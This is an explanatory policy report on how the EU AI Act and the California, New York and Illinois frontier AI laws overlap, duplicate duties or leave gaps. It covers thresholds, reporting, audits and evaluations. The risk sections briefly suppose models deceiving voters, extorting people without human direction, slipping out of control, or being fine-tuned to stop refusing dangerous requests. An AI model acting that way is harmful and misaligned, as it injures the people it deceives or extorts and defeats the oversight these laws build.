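# Gaps, conflicts and duplicated duties among overlapping AI laws

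## Which rules on advanced AI apply to the same developer?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law for companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. California passed a narrower statute in September 2025, New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All four laws require developers of very capable models to assess whether a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon, to explain how they keep that risk down, and to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong.

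A developer must comply with every one of these laws that applies to it. A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, earned $20 billion in revenue last year, and has customers in Paris, Chicago and Manhattan. It trains one model and sells access to it everywhere. The EU's rules apply because the model is on the European market. New York's cover any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", wherever the company has its offices. California's and Illinois's laws apply too. From January 2027 the company will have duties under four statutes for the same model, and it has probably also made voluntary commitments.

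A regime is a set of rules or commitments, together with the body (if any) that receives reports under it and enforces it.

### Training compute, the number that decides who is in

The laws pick out advanced models mainly by the amount of arithmetic that went into making them. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, over and over until the model's output improves. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. One such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total count. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip. The thresholds in these laws are totals, not speeds.)

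The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The three states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. For the usual kind of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the states'.

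The current version of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. If the company in the example uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the existing model becomes a frontier model under state law. A developer also comes under the act as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so its duties can begin before the model is finished.

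Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer knows the figure in advance and can document it. It is a crude indicator of danger, since it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. The EU allows for this by letting its AI Office exempt a model above the threshold or bring in one below it, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and keeps a comparison of the four laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the states' high compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

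Under the state laws, a company over the compute threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, and the hypothetical company easily qualifies as one.

### The European Union's Act and its Code

The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to medical devices, but the relevant rules here are its stricter duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that receives the reports, gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, so companies did not face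 fines for breaking them during the first year.

The Commission can now fine the company in the example. Article 101 of the Act allows fines on a provider of general-purpose models of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For this company, 3% is $600 million.

The Act states its duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, spells out what a company can do to meet them. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for managing systemic risk, send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market, and follow set procedures after an incident. Signing is voluntary, and the Code has no fines of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter; Meta declined to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every duty the Act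 places on it and, as METR notes, must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

### Three states, one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must then follow it, which makes the company's own policy enforceable in court. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents to the same office. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

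New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has most of the same parts but a shorter deadline for incident reports. Developers send these reports to a new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

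New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company also pays a share of the cost of running the regime. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing. That is $365,000 for a full year, a small sum for a company of this size.

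The deadline for registering is 1 January 2027, the day the statute begins to apply. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), reporting Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of 21 September, instead described registration as compulsory from November 2026. In that month the state only opened its online portal, on the 10th, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which draws on the governor's press release. It is less clear what the state will do to a company that misses the deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how enforcement would work.

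The Department of Financial Services wants summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless the company and the office agree on another schedule. The first summary, for January to March 2027, would be due by 30 April.

Illinois calls its law the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. The difference does not affect what the law requires. Developers must report incidents to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General at the same time. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the Agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.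 Both penalties match New York's. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures and its own framework, but need not give an opinion on whether its models are safe.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays only the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028. The requirements for a disclosure statement, incident reports, model reports and quarterly risk summaries therefore apply from 1 January 2027. During 2027, a large developer must summarise for Illinois the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. In practice, the developer will have a framework because California already requires one.

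| Regime | Who receives reports | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | European AI Office | No separate enforcement; a way to show compliance with the Act | None of its own | Published July 2025; signatories follow it since August 2025 |
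| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; DIGIT for missing or false disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | 1 January 2027, also the deadline for registration |
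| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Attorney General; the Agency for missing or false disclosure statements | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The largest penalty that any of the three states can seek for a first violation is one six-hundredth of what the hypothetical company could owe in Europe. The European regime is therefore a far greater financial threat, although state penalties apply per violation and can add up, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would harm the company beyond the penalty itself.

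Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the million-dollar state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP must report an incident in New York within 72 hours. If it fails to report, the act's main penalty clause does not apply to it.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law and relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies have also taken on voluntary duties, chiefly under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and under agreements that give a US government centre access to models for testing before release.

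### Why there are several regimes

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Such a law would have given the states less reason, and possibly less power, to write their own. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. President Trump then tried to discourage state laws with an executive order in December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws, and in June it set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Hochul opened a state centre for testing AI in November, and CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York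 Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that she wished lawmakers in Washington had done this.

The state laws look so alike because of a failed California bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in 2024. It put duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which focused mainly on transparency. Wiener followed with SB 53, which asks companies to publish and follow their own safety policies, as the leading ones were largely doing already. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

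New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law, and the bill was stricter than SB 53. Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but she and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise between the two states' texts. She signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that a second bill would rewrite it. The second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's text. It changed the definition of large developers from one based on compute to California's $500 million revenue test, and it cut the penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends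 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It also moved the starting date to January 2027.

Illinois then built on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and restored the outside evaluation that drafts of both had required but the final versions left out. CSIS interprets this history as a series of experiments in which heavy rules failed and moderate ones close to industry practice survived. That fits the record up to mid-2026, though the Illinois audit shows that later laws can also add requirements. New York may add more as well. Hochul has said that she is studying emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that act out of control, which is close to the most disputed provision of SB 1047.

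Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says New York matches California on some key definitions but calls other provisions "a marked departure". Both are right about different parts of the laws. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words, following California's model, but the laws differ over deadlines, recipients, registration and audits. The shared definitions spare companies some work. They also mean that a kind of event outside one state's definition will usually fall outside all three, so the second and third laws cover little that the first one misses.

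Complying with one state's law does not satisfy another's. The New York and Illinois acts each declare their duties "cumulative" with those under other law, so a report to California does not count as a report to New York.

### Duplication, conflict and gap

Overlapping AI laws can leave gaps, conflict with one another or duplicate duties, and people who complain about a "patchwork" of AI laws often don't distinguish between these problems.

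Two regimes duplicate each other when they require substantially the same work in a different form, at different times or for different recipients. For example, from January 2027 the invented company will have to send a summary of risk from internal use every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services in California, DIGIT in New York and the Emergency Management Agency in Illinois. The underlying assessment is the same for all three.

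Two laws conflict when a company cannot comply with both. This would happen if one law required a developer to publish its incident reports in full and another forbade it to disclose them. Conflicts in this strict sense are less common than tensions, in which meeting one duty makes another harder to meet. For instance, a short deadline for reporting an incident can take engineers away from containing it.

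A gap is a model, a risk or an event that no regime covers. Gaps often occur where the definitions of two regimes don't meet. For example, the developer of the earlier model, with its training total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, might sell it only in the United States and make no voluntary promises about it. A serious accident would then trigger no duty to report under any of the four laws, because the model is below the three states' thresholds and isn't on the European market. The drafters in Illinois seem to have noticed this gap, since their act says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below the threshold.

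## Which developers, models and risks does each law cover?

Definitions near the start of each of the four laws determine which models it covers, which company is responsible for them, how far the law reaches and which dangers the company must look for. The Illinois act, for example, can only encourage reports about smaller models because its duties apply to "frontier models", a term that excludes them. The EU's definitions differ from the states' on all four points.

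### Which models are general enough

The EU rules cover a model only if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however much compute its training took. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the compute threshold, but the Commission would exclude it because it performs only one narrow task.

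The states use the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots meet both definitions.

Specialised models probably meet neither definition, however large they are. For example, a company could train a model only on DNA and protein sequences that might help someone design a pathogen. Every regime lists biological weapons as a risk, but this model would not be general-purpose and most likely would not be a foundation model. Changing the compute thresholds wouldn't close that gap.

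### How each law counts compute

California and Illinois count compute the same way as New York, including compute used for later fine-tuning. The EU also counts cumulative compute toward its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it tells providers to keep tracking the total after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold a year later with further training.

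A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total then and send the notice at that point if the estimate crosses the threshold. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it.

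No state requires an equivalent notice from every frontier developer. New York and Illinois will require disclosure statements, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company could train a frontier model for months before any state had reason to know about it.

Distillation is harder to account for when counting training compute. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for far less compute. MultiState notes that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models but the final version leaves them out. As the state laws are worded, the large model's compute doesn't seem to count towards the small one's total.

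### Adding and exempting models

Under the EU's AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the procedure, a provider can try to rebut that presumption by arguing in its notice that its model is an exception.

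The provider has to prove its argument with benchmark results and other evidence of what the model can do. It can't succeed by describing its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk those safeguards hold back. All the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and compute. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

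No state official has a similar power. All three statutes cover a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but none covers a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if tests show that it can guide someone through making a nerve agent.

The European Commission judges whether a model's capabilities are "high-impact" by comparing it with the most advanced models of the day. A model that counted in 2025 might therefore drop out of the category in 2028 merely because newer ones had overtaken it. This is sensible if the aim is to concentrate on the most advanced models, but it makes less sense for weapons risks, because instructions for making a pathogen don't become safer when a better model comes out.

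### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

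The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee what a change on that scale will do. It also concedes that few modifications are currently this large. Small modifications can matter too, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take very little compute. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible for such a change, even though it would fall below the one-third indicator, because the guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

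The state laws, by contrast, may leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and release it for anyone to download, and a start-up might then add 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model and has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). New York's definition is the same. Neither company seems to meet it, because the start-up used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the first company never trained a frontier model.

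On the most natural reading, the modified model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, so nobody has to report an accident with it. A court might instead attribute all the compute to the start-up, and Illinois's shorter definition leaves more room for that. The start-up would normally not be responsible in Europe either, because its modification used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original model's 9 × 10^25. The first company would remain responsible there for its own model, but not for the start-up's changes.

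### The revenue test

The states' $500 million test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are any companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner. A corporation with large revenues therefore can't avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

New York replaced a test based on compute cost with this revenue test, according to the National Law Review. An investor-funded company that spends $3 billion on training and sells nothing would be large by compute cost but small by revenue. The revenue test also lags because it uses the previous year's figure. A company that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, perhaps a year after its model came into wide use.

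California's legislators knowingly accepted this limit. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test.

### Where each law reaches

The EU rules apply when a provider places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A provider can do this by selling access through a programming interface, offering the model in a phone app or website chatbot, releasing it as a free download or, in some cases, using it internally. If an American developer sells its model to an American app maker and the app then goes on sale in Germany, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. The app maker becomes the provider instead if the developer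 has excluded European distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way".

New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California's law has no such limit. MultiState suggests that New York's narrower wording could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws burdening interstate trade. The Illinois General Assembly's text includes the words "in this State" in its disclosure-statement duty but not in its definition of a frontier developer.

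The differences hardly matter for a company that sells nationally. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption. A Manhattan university that trained a model past 10^26 FLOP for academic research would have no duties under New York's law, but SB 53, as worded, would require it to report a critical safety incident to California. Few universities could afford to train such a model today, so the exemption has little effect for now.

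### Which dangers count

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice narrows this to four risks that its signatories must assess. The state laws define "catastrophic risk" by both a list of causes and a minimum amount of harm. METR compares the Code's four risks with the states' list.

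| | EU, under the Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level assistance |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without oversight | Not on the list | Yes |
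| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |

Harmful manipulation is the most obvious difference. If a model changed the result of an election through a campaign of personalised deception, without killing anyone or damaging property, the states' definition wouldn't cover it.

The difference over cyberattacks may matter more. Both lists include them, but if a criminal gang uses a model to write malware and pick targets while directing every step, the model is acting under human oversight. The attack could cause $2 billion in damage and still fall outside the states' definition. The single-incident rule narrows the definition further. Forty unconnected thefts of $30 million each total $1.2 billion, but each is far below the threshold.

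Some harms are only on the states' list, but the gap in European coverage is smaller than it appears in the table. A model that extorted money from thousands of people without human direction would probably count as a loss of control, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is open-ended anyway. The states' laws cover only the harms they list, and they exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. People could dispute whether that exclusion applies when a model gathers scattered facts from two hundred papers into one usable set of instructions.

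The advantage of a fixed amount of harm is that a company's lawyers and a state official can agree on what 50 deaths means more easily than on what "significant impact" means. However, a model that would probably kill 40 people does not legally pose a catastrophic risk.

### Four developers compared

The table shows how these definitions combine for four hypothetical developers, listing each one's duties once the Illinois framework and audit rules begin in 2028. All four sell in the three states, and all except the last sell in the EU.

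| Developer | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $200 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts an exemption | None | None | None |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic model report, incident reports, whistleblower protections | Basic model report, incident reports | Same as California |
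| C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion | Systemic-risk duties | B's duties, plus a framework, published risk assessments and internal-use summaries | The same additions, plus registration | The same additions, plus registration and a yearly audit |
| D: same as C, but off the EU market | None while the exclusion holds | Same as C | Same as C | Same as C |

Developer A has the same basic duties in Europe as Developer C, with one-fiftieth of the revenue. It also has the best chance of an exemption, because the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. In the United States, none of the three laws applies to it.

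Three states require Developer B to tell them about a disaster, but none requires it to look for the danger beforehand. The model report B must produce, which a California State Assembly analysis calls a "high-level transparency report", covers matters such as languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Among the laws in the table, only the EU's requires B to assess what its model could do, and that duty would end if B stopped selling in Europe.

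Besides declining European customers, Developer D needs an exclusion clear enough to bind the companies that build on its model. If one of them ignores the exclusion and launches an app in Paris, that company becomes the provider and has to evaluate a model whose weights it may never have seen. None of the four laws requires D itself to assess harmful manipulation or cyberattacks that people direct.

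### How the thresholds age

The capability a model can reach below a fixed FLOP threshold rises over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated how fast this happens by placing many models and tests on a single scale of capability. Such estimates are quite uncertain, because many developers don't publish their training compute and a gain on general tests may not carry over to dangerous abilities. It is safer to calculate with both a slow rate and a fast one, here assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three or six each year.

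If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. A capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or about 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Even at a twofold rate, the same drop takes only 3.3 years.

Matching a model while staying just under the states' threshold takes much less time. Developer C used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A competitor could match C's model with 10^26 FLOP after less than eight months at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. Developer A could match it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP after about 21 or 13 months, respectively. A would then have no duties in any of the three states where C has duties for an equally capable model. These figures assume that the savings apply equally to every developer and every kind of ability, which may well be wrong.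 For instance, the most recent savings could be trade secrets.

More models will also cross the thresholds as developers spend more on training. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. The laws may then cover many unremarkable models while missing some capable ones.

The lawmakers expected some of this and provided for updates. *Article 51*, which sets the EU threshold, requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. The Commission can do that without a new act of Parliament, but the version in force on 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them.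 New York's office will report recommended updates from 2028, and Illinois's agency from 2029.

The technology changes faster than that. Even at the threefold rate, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP when California's law took effect in January 2026 would require less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the time Illinois's first report is due.

### Why the laws use these numbers anyway

A capability-based test couldn't give developers the advance notice that a compute threshold does, because someone would have to train and evaluate the model before finding out whether the law required an evaluation. The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but defend it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. SB 53 similarly tells the Department of Technology that any new definition should be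 simple, knowable in advance and verifiable by outsiders.

The revenue test can be defended even though revenue has no connection with danger. A framework, quarterly summaries and an audit cost a company with thousands of employees little relative to its income, but they could take up much of a small company's attention. Few companies were training models with more than 10^26 FLOP when California passed its law, so the test spared small firms without excusing many dangerous models. That defence weakens with each company like B that crosses the threshold.

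The case against both thresholds is strongest in the three states, where no other criterion can bring a model under the law. The Commission can respond to evidence by designating models itself, although this helps only if it learns about a dangerous model in time.

The federal executive order on voluntary testing takes a third approach. It sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, according to Crowell & Moring. An official can change a threshold much faster than a legislature can, although a developer planning next year's training run would be less certain what the threshold will be. California's department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that doing so fits the purposes of SB 53.

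## What must a developer do more than once, and do any duties contradict each other?

Developer C, which has $10 billion in revenue, plans to release a new model on 1 June 2028 in Europe and all three states. It has signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, and the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits have applied since January. C must write or update seven kinds of document.

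| Document | Who gets it | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | AI Office, unredacted | Approved by 18 May; sent within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| State framework | Anyone, on C's website | Already in force; reviewed yearly | The text, with redactions |
| EU model report | AI Office | By 1 June, then usually every six months | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
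| State transparency report | Anyone, on C's website | By 1 June | The text, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Offices in California, New York and Illinois | Every three months, unless C arranges another schedule | Nothing in California or Illinois |
| Illinois audit report | The Agency and the Attorney General | Yearly; within 30 days of C receiving it | A summary and a redacted copy |
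| Disclosure statement | Offices in New York and Illinois | Before operating in the state; Illinois requires yearly renewal | In Illinois, a list of the companies that have filed |

C can use the same test results for each document. Most of the extra work is writing them up differently each time.

### Can one framework serve everyone?

C can publish one framework for California, New York and Illinois. METR finds that New York requires more detail than California, so C should write the framework to New York's standard. C can then check it against the ten topics in the Illinois act, which include the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models that C uses internally.

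The EU framework shares many requirements with the state laws and adds others. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial website that reproduces the Code's text; Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. For each of the Code's four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The state laws don't require this forecast, and they don't cover harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four risks.

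C could put all of this into one document, publish it and send it to the AI Office. The Code permits that, but C's lawyers might advise against it because the states can penalise C for breaking its published framework. Suppose C's European framework promises a round of quick tests every time training compute doubles. If C includes that promise in its published state framework and then misses a round, the Illinois Attorney General can sue. Illinois has no such claim if the promise appears only in the European document. C therefore has a reason to keep a shorter framework for the states and a longer one for the AI Office, even though a single document would mean less paperwork.

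Both the Code and the Illinois act require C to review its framework every year. After a material change, Illinois gives C 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for the change. The Code requires C to send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of approving it, with a changelog that explains how and why it changed. C can use the same explanation for both.

### The model report and the system card

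Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York requires the transparency report before or at deployment. Illinois has the same deadline. It accepts a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model, if the card contains the required information. Since the three states ask for nearly the same contents, C can use one card for all of them. C must also provide its risk summaries in a machine-readable format for Illinois.

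The card can't replace the EU model report, which must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Finally, it outlines C's plans for developing the model over the next six months, which C would probably not want its competitors to see.

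It is easier for C to write the model report first and take the card from it. The card can then serve as the public summary that the Code sometimes requires, if it also describes C's safeguards and covers harmful manipulation.

If the AI Office considers C to be acting in good faith, C may send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, around 22 June. The states give no such extension, so C could publish the public card three weeks before finishing the report that the card is supposed to summarise.

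The two kinds of report may also come to differ after release. Suppose C lets the model control a web browser in September. If browser access materially undermines C's earlier case for accepting the risks, C must reassess the model and update the EU report before it releases the change. The states require a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and the Illinois act leaves the company to explain in its own framework how it decides what counts. C might therefore have to update its EU report without having to produce a new one for the states.

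Even without such a change, C must send the AI Office an updated report by 1 December if the model is still among C's most capable models on the market. The Code waives this requirement if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if C will release a more capable model within a month.

### Internal use and registration

C can also write one summary of internal-use risk for all three states. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page of the California Office of Emergency Services, quotes the rule that lets a company choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. C can therefore follow New York's calendar quarters everywhere, writing four summaries a year and filing each in all three states, for a total of twelve filings.

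The EU has no equivalent of the quarterly state summaries. Its model report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models, so C can reuse some of the same material. But if a company used a powerful model internally for a year without selling it, the state summaries would cover that year, and the EU report might not exist yet unless the Commission counted the internal use as placing the model on the European market.

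C can keep one file of company details for its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the address of every office C has in the state. If C is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years.

### Testing the model and auditing the company

Illinois requires an audit because the earlier laws rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move towards independent verification. The Code also involves outsiders, but in a different role.

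According to METR, a signatory to the Code should have external evaluators test each new frontier model, and should have them test its most capable models at least every six months afterwards. METR says this isn't required for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. They may also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is.

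The Illinois auditor examines the company and can see unredacted documents, but may have to read them on C's premises without taking notes or copies. In the final report, the auditor states whether C substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses C's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules.

Suppose C promises in its framework to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. C runs the test, but the model refuses most of the questions and C records a low risk. An auditor could correctly conclude that C followed its framework, while an evaluator who tests a version without safeguards might find that the model gives expert help. In another year, the evaluator might find nothing alarming, while the auditor discovers that C's executives never held the safety review that the framework requires before each release.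 Each check can catch a failure that the other would probably miss, so requiring both isn't duplication.

The two checks can also reinforce each other. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk. If C copies its voluntary commitment on external evaluators from the European Code into that section, the Illinois auditor will check whether C kept it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it didn't.

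C might want to hire one firm for both jobs. Neither text clearly forbids this, but the Code's evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and Illinois bars an auditor that has a financial interest in the developer. A firm that earned large testing fees from C might violate either rule. The firm would also have to audit C's use of outside evaluators, including itself.

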